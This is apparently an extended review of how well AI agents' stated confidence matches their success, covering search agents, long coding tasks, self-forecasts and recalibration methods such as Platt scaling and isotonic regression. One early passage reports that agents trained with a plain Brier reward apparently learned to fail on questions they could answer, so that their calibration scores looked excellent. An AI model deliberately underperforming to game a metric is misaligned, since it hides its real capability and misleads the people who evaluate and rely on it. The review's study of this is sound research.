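| Model | Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
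| | plain Brier | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| | margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right answers only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| | plain Brier | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| | margin-separated | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-4B | right answers only | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 | 0.874 |
| | plain Brier | 28.5% | 0.115 | 33.1% | 0.036 | 0.973 |
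| | margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 | 0.929 |

The plain Brier reward gives the best calibration and discrimination on SimpleQA Verified, but the agents trained with it perform worst. On Natural Questions, the 3B agent's scores match those of an agent that answers 22% of questions correctly with 100% confidence, 9% incorrectly with 100% confidence, and 69% incorrectly with 0% confidence. That agent would get 78% of questions wrong, whereas the 3B agent got only 57% wrong under ordinary training, so the 3B agent had apparently learned to fail on many questions it could have answered. An agent can easily predict errors it has learned to make, so its ECE and AUROC look excellent.

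The margin-separated reward reduced ECE by between a third and two-thirds, with almost no loss of accuracy and sometimes a gain. The version with $\lambda = 1/3$ did nearly as well in most cases, as expected from their similar formulas. An ECE of 0.24 to 0.30 on Natural Questions is still poor. For the 3B and 4B agents, ECE also nearly equals the Brier score. The two are always equal when an agent states only 0% or 100%, so users of these agents probably get something closer to a yes-or-no warning than a graded probability.

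Xuan and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, which barely helped. But they set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to labelled questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of what ordinary recalibration could achieve. The rise in AUROC is better evidence for the training, because rescaling a single stated confidence cannot produce it.

Xuan and colleagues then connected the agents to live web search, which they describe as noisier than the old copy of Wikipedia. The agents trained for calibration were again better calibrated than the ordinary ones, with accuracy within a point of theirs. Live search also raised the ordinary 3B agent's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 34.8% to 76.2%. At that accuracy, its ECE would have been only 0.24 even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, compared with 0.61 before. Better search results can therefore improve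 calibration more than a new reward does.

The margin-separated reward also improved calibration when the 3B model used a code interpreter, lowering ECE from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. Without that reward, the code agent was about as badly calibrated on AIME as the search agent was on HotpotQA, so a verification tool does little to prevent miscalibration when the problems are too hard for the model.

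### Larger models with and without search

OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check, is the usual source for the claim that browsing raises calibration error. Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, *BrowseComp-ZH*, and reported the same trend. With search, DeepSeek-R1's calibration error rose from 59% to 65%, and its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%.

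If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. Search therefore seems to have lowered this model's confidence, whereas it raised the 3B model's. Calibration still got worse because accuracy fell more than confidence did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable search results overrode what the model already knew. The search version ran only one round of retrieval, and the questions may have put it at a disadvantage because annotators rewrote any that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek could easily answer with search.

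Search didn't always raise calibration error either. DeepSeek-V3 had a calibration error of 72% without search, while the standard mode of DeepSeek's search product, which presumably ran the same model, had 66%. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches repeatedly, had the highest accuracy of any system (42.9%) and by far the lowest calibration error (9%).

Kale comes closer to agreeing with the small-model study, reporting that confidence became inflated once models could search. But search also raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about fixed facts from 75.5% to 90.7%. With that gain, even a model that always stated 100% confidence would see its ECE fall from 0.245 to 0.093. GPT-5's calibration could therefore have worsened only if it was well calibrated without search or became underconfident in some answers with it.

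The same experiment suggests that the number of searches can help predict whether an answer is right. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 78% of the time when it searched once and 35% of the time when it searched twice, the maximum allowed. A second search probably meant that the first had failed. An operator can count searches at no extra cost, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect them.

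*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested how well ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the outcomes of 150 prediction markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. Each model's score was 1 minus the ratio of its Brier score to the market price's Brier score, so 0 means the model did as well as the market. Search raised the overall scores of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59.

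The gains were largest just before the markets closed, when news reports may have nearly revealed the outcome. Search made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search (−0.005) but did much worse with search (−0.484). The better Brier scores show that search usually made the probabilities more useful, even if it made some more extreme, but they don't prove that calibration improved.

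Two other comparisons seem relevant but don't measure a model's calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that models with search correctly identified how confident experts were in scientific statements 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models without search. This measures how accurately models report other people's confidence. The web page *Humanity’s Last Exam* lists Claude Mythos Preview's accuracy on 2,500 very hard questions as 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with search and code, but gives no confidence figures. If the model was overconfident without tools, using them would have worsened its calibration only if its mean confidence rose by more than about eight points.

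### Search quality and harder questions

If accuracy drives most of the change, the same model should be better calibrated with a better search program. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 BrowseComp questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Each model searched the collection with either the keyword program BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which finds far more of the relevant documents.

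| Model | Accuracy: BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding | Calibration error: BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 13.5% | 9.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 51.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

Calibration error fell for most models, but rose for o3 and slightly for Qwen3-32B. It varied much more between models than between search programs. With BM25, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was three times as high. An operator may therefore gain more from choosing a different model than from improving the search.

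More searching did not reliably reduce calibration error. Chen and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which made them search many more times. With the better search program, the 20-billion-parameter model's error fell from 36% to 28%, but the 120-billion-parameter model's stayed at about 41%. With BM25, the larger model's error rose from 44% to 46%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say that error tended to fall as reasoning effort increased. Letting GPT-4.1 read whole documents instead of excerpts raised its accuracy by eight points but left its calibration error at 54%, so its confidence probably rose about as much as its accuracy.

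Making the evidence harder to use has the opposite effect. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the supporting documents into other languages. The agents generally searched more often, but their accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points and their calibration error rose, evidently because their confidence didn't fall enough to match.

The strongest models now answer more than 90% of BrowseComp questions correctly, so their mean confidence can exceed their accuracy by less than 10 points on that test. *LoHoSearch* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 544 questions assembled from links between obscure Wikipedia entries. GPT-5.5 was right 34.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 48%, so its mean confidence was probably above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 was right less often, 15.6% of the time, but its calibration error was lower, at 31%, which suggests a mean confidence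 of about 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 13.3% and a calibration error of 72%.

These figures are noisy because some models left out the confidence they were supposed to state. Zhao and colleagues also removed questions that a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent answered correctly in repeated attempts. A system calibrated on ordinary questions can look overconfident on a set chosen for difficulty, as with the router that passed on only hard questions, so a high error on LoHoSearch doesn't mean that the same agent is equally overconfident in everyday use.

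Search agents' stated confidence can help rank their answers even when it is far from their actual accuracy. In *BrowseConf* (2025), the most accurate agent was right only 53% of the time on BrowseComp when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. But agents were almost never right when they stated less than 70%, and above 95% they were right more than twice as often as on average. Zhao and colleagues selected the most confident of 16 answers by DeepSeek-V4-Flash to each question. This raised accuracy from about 9% to 24.6% and beat majority voting, even though the model's calibration error was 48%.

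None of these benchmarks can show whether an agent becomes overconfident while reading search results or while writing its answer. *DualStake* (2026) separates the two by asking the agent for its confidence after every search and again after it answers. The agent has the same evidence after its last search as it does after answering, so a jump in confidence between those two points would come from writing the answer.

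## Can an agent judge its chances over a long task?

An agent that fixes a software bug may take dozens of steps, and the user wants to know whether the bug is gone at the end. Suppose a task takes twenty independent steps, each step has a 95% chance of going right, and a single mistake spoils the task. The chance of success is then

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

An agent that gives its confidence in the last step would report 95%, which is accurate for that step but 59 percentage points too high for the whole task. For the task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

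Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step gives a useful estimate of its chance of completing the whole task only if each figure is very accurate. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the agent has a 95% chance of completing each one, which gives it a 36% chance of completing them all. If the agent estimates its chance at 98% per step, it is overconfident by only three points on each step, but the product is 67%, which is 31 points too high.

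In practice, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested a GPT-5 model and Claude Sonnet 4 on four lengths of embodied task, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated setting. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude's from 96% to 4%.

### What the simple product leaves out

The exact chance that all $T$ steps go right is a product of conditional chances:

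$$\Pr(\text{all right}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(\text{step } t \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right}).$$

An agent's success rate on whole tasks can differ a lot from its average accuracy per step, because mistakes are often correlated. Suppose each task has twenty steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the agent misunderstands the request on 5% of tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest, its step accuracy and its success rate are both 95%. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every task, at a random step, its step accuracy is still 95% but it never succeeds. A step accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 95%.

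*Multi-step SWE* (2026) measured both quantities for nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 coding tasks in which agents build on their own earlier code. The share of steps that passed fell from 41% in the first fifth of a task to 28% in the last. Over the same span, the share of runs still on track, presumably those that had passed every step so far, fell from 35% to 9%. A confidence of 28% near the end would therefore have been right for the average step but about three times too high for the average run. The steps were far from independent. If each had an independent 35% chance of passing, only about one run in 200 would pass five in a row.

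A mistake can also distort later confidence. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes how a confident but wrong action can produce a misleading tool result, which makes the next step look more certain than it is. High confidence at ten later steps may then be no better evidence that the agent will succeed than its confidence at the first wrong step.

An agent's chances improve if it can recover from mistakes. If it notices and repairs four out of five, a step that starts with a 95% chance of going right ends up right 99% of the time, and twenty such steps all succeed 82% of the time. Some mistakes also don't matter, such as opening a useless web page. If only five of the twenty steps could spoil the task, the chance of success would be 77% even without repairs.

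There are often many valid ways to complete a long task, so it may be unclear whether a particular step was correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore argues that an agent's confidence at each step should be the probability that the whole attempt will succeed. In most of the experiments below, researchers ask for that probability directly.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

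*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all frontier models at the time, on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro is a set of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Each model tried every task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success.

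The second agent could read files but could not run code. Before the work began, it saw the problem and the existing code. During the work, it saw the other agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In one version of the final review, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table compares the average estimates with the share of tasks solved.

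| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was too high by at least 20 points. The estimates were also weak predictors of which tasks would succeed. The next table gives their AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

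| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

Most of the intervals include 0.5, the score for guessing. The best Brier score among the conditions in these two tables was 0.26, for Claude after it looked for bugs. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, and always saying 27% would have scored about 0.20.

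All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the later reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the agent gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the fix required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer gave 82%, but the patch failed. This explanation is reasonable, but the differences could easily be due to chance. If each model's true AUROC were the same before and after the work, and the three comparisons were independent, the earlier estimates would score higher in all three one time in eight.

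Estimates made during the work changed in a different way. The table gives the average estimate at three points, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | A quarter through | Halfway | Three-quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed. Claude's estimates fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. Halfway through, its estimates were on average only 10 points too high, but they hardly distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed.

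Claude's average rose from 17% to 61% once the reviewer saw the finished patch. Some of that increase may come from the difference in prompts. The prompt used during the work asked about signs of confusion, while the standard final prompt asked whether the patch was correct.

OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some are too strict, too vague or misleading, so a good patch can fail. If the sample of 100 contained 30 broken tasks, and the models had solved all of them despite being marked as failing, their true success rates would be at most 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. Broken tasks could explain much of the gap, but not all of it. They could also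 make AUROC look worse than it is, because no reviewer can predict a faulty test.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, the standard reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed, a one-line fix that added a missing field to a list. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the program would still drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

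That reviewer clearly found something, but general pessimism could also lower the average estimate. When only a quarter of patches work, subtracting ten points from every estimate improves calibration without any new information. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the prompt lowered estimates for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Drop for good patches | Drop for bad patches | AUROC, standard to bug-finding |
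|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT, the drop was practically uniform. Kaddour and colleagues then applied Platt scaling to the standard review's estimates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from confidence to observed success. In one common form, it adjusts the log-odds of a confidence $c$ with two fitted constants:

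$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b.$$

This is temperature scaling with an added constant $b$, which can lower every estimate at once. It reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. An operator with labelled past cases could therefore calibrate GPT better without running the longer review.

The 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds because, with an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted estimates probably all lie fairly close to 35%, which is much like reporting the average every time. Platt scaling corrected the level of the estimates but did not improve their weak ranking.

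For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, which a fixed curve can't do. Looking for bugs may therefore add information for these two models. But the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the question remains open.

The prompt also made the models agree less with one another. Before the work, all three predicted the same result on 87% of tasks but were right on only 13% of those. After looking for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Agreement among the three models was therefore a very poor check on their forecasts.

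### Choosing which jobs to accept

An agent's forecast of its own success matters most when failure has serious consequences and the agent can decline the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks without attempting them. All were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

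They then offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so a contract with success probability $p$ was worth $2p - 1$ dollars on average. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting or declining all of them would earn nothing. After each job, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and the whole history stayed in its prompt.

Even after repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became much more selective and earned more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. Discrimination improved only slightly, so the higher profits came mostly from accepting fewer contracts.

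The models' decisions were consistent with their own forecasts, with each model mostly accepting contracts above some confidence threshold and declining those below it. The losses came from inaccurate forecasts, so better forecasts would lead directly to better decisions. If an agent believes a job has a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 40%, it expects to earn 40 cents but loses 20 cents on average.

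These two experiments were run with hidden reasoning switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its forecast. The results may understate how well a reasoning model can predict when it can reason first.

### When does confidence become informative?

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of succeeding. In the prompt, the researchers warned the agent that some tasks might be impossible and told it that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

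The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

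Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during the work, so the direction of change seems to depend on the setup. Their estimates came from a separate agent reviewing the record, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. The tasks and models also differed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that this older benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training.

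On research tasks, an agent's chances are much easier to judge at the end of a run than in the middle. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on web research and expert-level questions, asking for a confidence figure at every step. At the end of a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the five signals tracked exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Averaging over earlier steps or combining the signals barely helped.

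They attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent looked for a former headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when combining two clues led it to the right person. The early estimates applied to searches that the agent soon abandoned. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. After the last change, confidence became steadily more predictive.

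The simple product leaves out this recovery, which also limits what an operator can do with an early warning. Li and colleagues compared a system that made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped with one that let it finish and restarted the task if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three sets of questions they tested.

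Signs of failure appear earlier in coding tasks, perhaps because a bad change to a file persists, while a bad search can be forgotten. On command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Kaddour and colleagues reported much weaker figures, which may be partly because their reviewers couldn't run tests, which a coding agent normally can.

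Confidence distinguished successes from failures well but was poorly calibrated. Halfway through the research tasks, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, with an expected calibration error of 0.34.

An AUROC measured during a task can also be misleading. Hathidara points out that confidence may predict success because the task is easy, this attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. A predictor given only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86 on recorded runs in three simulated environments. Comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, removes the effects of difficulty and timing. After training on final outcomes, Hathidara's agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling good attempts from bad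 ones at the same task.

### Agents that ask for clarification

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because the request left something out. If a user asks for a shirt without giving a size, the agent can't tell from a low confidence score whether to search more carefully or ask the user for the size.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports two numbers at each step: its confidence that the next action will help, and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. If the uncertainty passes a threshold, the agent asks the user for clarification. The method needs only a prompt, so it works with closed models.

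Matsnev tested the method with five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, after removing important details from half of the requests. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that the agent noticed. On the household tasks, the method's two numbers improved F1 by 73% over a single confidence figure, and by 36% over a version that also kept past confidence figures in the agent's memory.

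These are relative gains, and an agent can get a high F1 score without judging when to ask. When half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks scores 0.67. In ordinary use, incomplete requests might be much rarer and needless questions more annoying, so the threshold for asking would need adjusting. The results also show only that the agent's uncertainty about the request is useful for deciding when to ask, not that it is calibrated.

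### Newer agents and much longer tasks

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are now about a year old, and agents have improved greatly since. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4. Agents get between 4 and 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They can test their work on some example cases, but their final score comes from hidden ones. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for the estimated best attainable result.

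After each run, the same model read the record of its work and forecast the hidden score, with an 80% interval. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points on average. The true score was inside the interval in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. The models were forecasting a score, so the size of their error isn't directly comparable with that of an overestimated chance of success, but the error is in the same direction.

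The agents were better at comparing their attempts. Choosing whichever of eight attempts had the highest forecast gained 41% of what a perfect choice would have gained. The agents overestimated how well their work would transfer to new cases. They expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but they scored 18 points lower. In one software attempt out of seven, the program passed every check on the examples and scored zero on the hidden cases.

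More checking didn't solve this. Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour on finished work from two of the tasks, with either a neutral instruction or an instruction to validate every change. The validation instruction made agents more cautious about changing their work, but the average score was the same. The forecasting prompt, somewhat like the bug-finding prompt, also asked for the main risk, but the forecasts were still far too high. A reviewer that checks only the cases it already has may miss the problems that matter.

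### How much of the overconfidence comes from hard tests?

Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a frontier agent already did well, and they caution that their results don't describe typical engineering work. SWE-bench Pro was also difficult for the models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Difficult tasks leave more room for overconfidence, since an agent that solves 22% of its tasks can be overconfident by up to 78 points, compared with 5 points for one that solves 95%.

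Selecting hard tasks can also make a calibrated agent look overconfident, as with the router that forwarded only hard questions. The effect is strongest when a benchmark drops tasks that the tested agent can solve. Benchmarks usually select tasks based on other models' results, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks, an easier set designed to be manageable for small models and a harder one.

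| Model | Easier set: solved | Overconfidence | Harder set: solved | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Tmax-9B's success rate was 24 percentage points lower on the harder tasks, but its overconfidence grew by only two points because its forecasts fell almost as much. A low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large gap between forecasts and results. The other two models also lowered their forecasts, so all three had some idea of which set was harder. GLM-5.2 was still overconfident when it solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

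The strongest of the three models was the least overconfident, which supports part of the objection. Agents in ordinary use have more familiar tasks and higher success rates, so they are probably overconfident by much less than the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues measured after the agents had finished their tasks. But none of these studies sampled tasks from ordinary use, so how overconfident those agents are is unknown.

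## Can a system be better calibrated than its model?

A system can be much better calibrated than the model inside it. The simplest method, recalibration, is to record how often the system succeeds at each level of confidence and correct later figures to match. If a coding agent reports 73% confidence but succeeds on 35% of its tasks, the operator can replace the 73% with 35% without changing the agent. Recalibration corrects the reported confidence but adds no information about any particular task. To get that information, the system needs more evidence, which it can get by analysing the record of its own work or by combining several forecasts.

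### Fitting a correction to the system's results

The operator should fit the correction to complete runs, with the same prompts, search tools and selection rules that users get, because each of these can change the success rate. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to coding agents, fits two constants, one that stretches or shrinks the log-odds and one that shifts them. Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. It sorts the runs by confidence, and wherever a group has a lower success rate than the group just below it in confidence, it merges the two and gives them their combined rate. In this example, with 100 runs in each group, it merges the two middle groups.

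| Reported confidence | Observed success rate | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 40% | 45% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

Isotonic regression can follow a rising curve of any shape, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points when a group contains 100 runs, and ten points when it contains 25. Platt scaling uses every run to fit the same two constants, so it can work with fewer runs if the true curve has roughly the right shape. This matters for agents because each labelled case may take hours of computation and need an expert to grade it.

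*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 498 yes-or-no questions about future events. The uncorrected forecasts, each an average of ten forecasts by OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.1140. The table shows the score after correction with each of two curves, one fitted to the other questions in the same set and one fitted to an older set.

| Method | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on an older set |
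|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

Platt scaling did better both times, and isotonic regression fitted on the older set barely helped. These results come from only one system, but they fit the usual advice to prefer the simpler curve when labelled cases are scarce or come from a different source.

Neither method can improve discrimination much. Platt scaling with a positive multiplier keeps the confidence figures in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties, which changes AUROC slightly, but it can't move an answer with 60% confidence above one with 70%.

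A calibrator with more information can improve the ranking. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trained one on both the outcomes of past events and human forecasts of them. For Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, it lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. Platt scaling could not have raised AUROC. The human forecasts were still far better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

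### Using the record of the whole run

Zhang and colleagues look for additional evidence in the token probabilities of an agent's entire run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, first records the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens at every point. It then summarizes each step by its average confidence, entropy and a few measures of how unevenly confidence is spread over the tokens. Finally, it summarizes how these figures vary across steps, which gives 48 numerical features in four families.

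| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | average change in confidence between steps, largest drop |
| Position | 14 | confidence and entropy in the first step and in the last |
| Stability | 10 | average entropy over all steps, and how much it varies |
| Structure | 5 | number of steps, tokens per step |

A logistic regression turns the features $x_1, \dots, x_{48}$ into a probability of success:

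$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \cdots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}$$

Platt scaling is the same regression with a single feature, the log-odds of the original confidence. With 48 features and only a few hundred labelled runs, the regression could easily fit noise, so Zhang and colleagues penalize large weights. One version keeps all the features. The other sets many weights to zero and usually did better. It kept between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. On SimpleQA, with 100 to 400 labelled runs, the method had lower and steadier error than five more flexible alternatives, including two neural networks that take the raw sequence of probabilities as input.

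They tested the method on eight benchmarks with 165 to 500 tasks each, scoring each run with a calibrator fitted on other runs. The agents wrote Python code and could call tools such as web search. The table compares the version that uses fewer features to the agent's stated confidence and to the average token probability in its last step, after temperature scaling.

| Benchmark | Confidence figure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
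|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | stated | 0.121 | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| | last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.178 | 0.698 |
| | whole run | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | stated | 0.454 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| | last step, temperature-scaled | 0.139 | 0.258 | 0.610 |
| | whole run | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | stated | 0.656 | 0.531 | 0.614 |
| | last step, temperature-scaled | 0.436 | 0.278 | 0.628 |
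| | whole run | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |

The most striking result is the drop in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC is only 0.644, so the method seems to have learned little about which answers were right. For comparison, a forecaster who always reports the agent's overall success rate $p$ has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of $p(1-p)$.

Zhang and colleagues don't report $p$, but their other scores imply it. When a confidence figure is too high by about the same amount on every task,

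$$\text{Brier} \approx \text{ECE}^2 + p(1-p).$$

Before temperature scaling, the last-step figure had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561, which implies a $p(1-p)$ of about 0.09 and a success rate of about 10%. A constant forecast of 10% would therefore have had a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the new method. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples from this test, the method lowers confidence in a wrong answer from 97% to 5%, but the constant forecast would have been 10% without using the answer at all. The method does rank answers better than a constant can. But with only about 50 right answers among 500 tasks, its small lead in AUROC over stated confidence could be due to chance.

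The comparison with temperature scaling is also less impressive than it looks. Temperature scaling divides log-odds by a constant, which can move a high confidence toward 50% but never below it. If the agent is right 10% of the time and every confidence starts above 50%, the ECE can't fall below 0.40, and the reported figure is 0.436. Platt scaling could have lowered the average confidence to 10%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it among their baselines.

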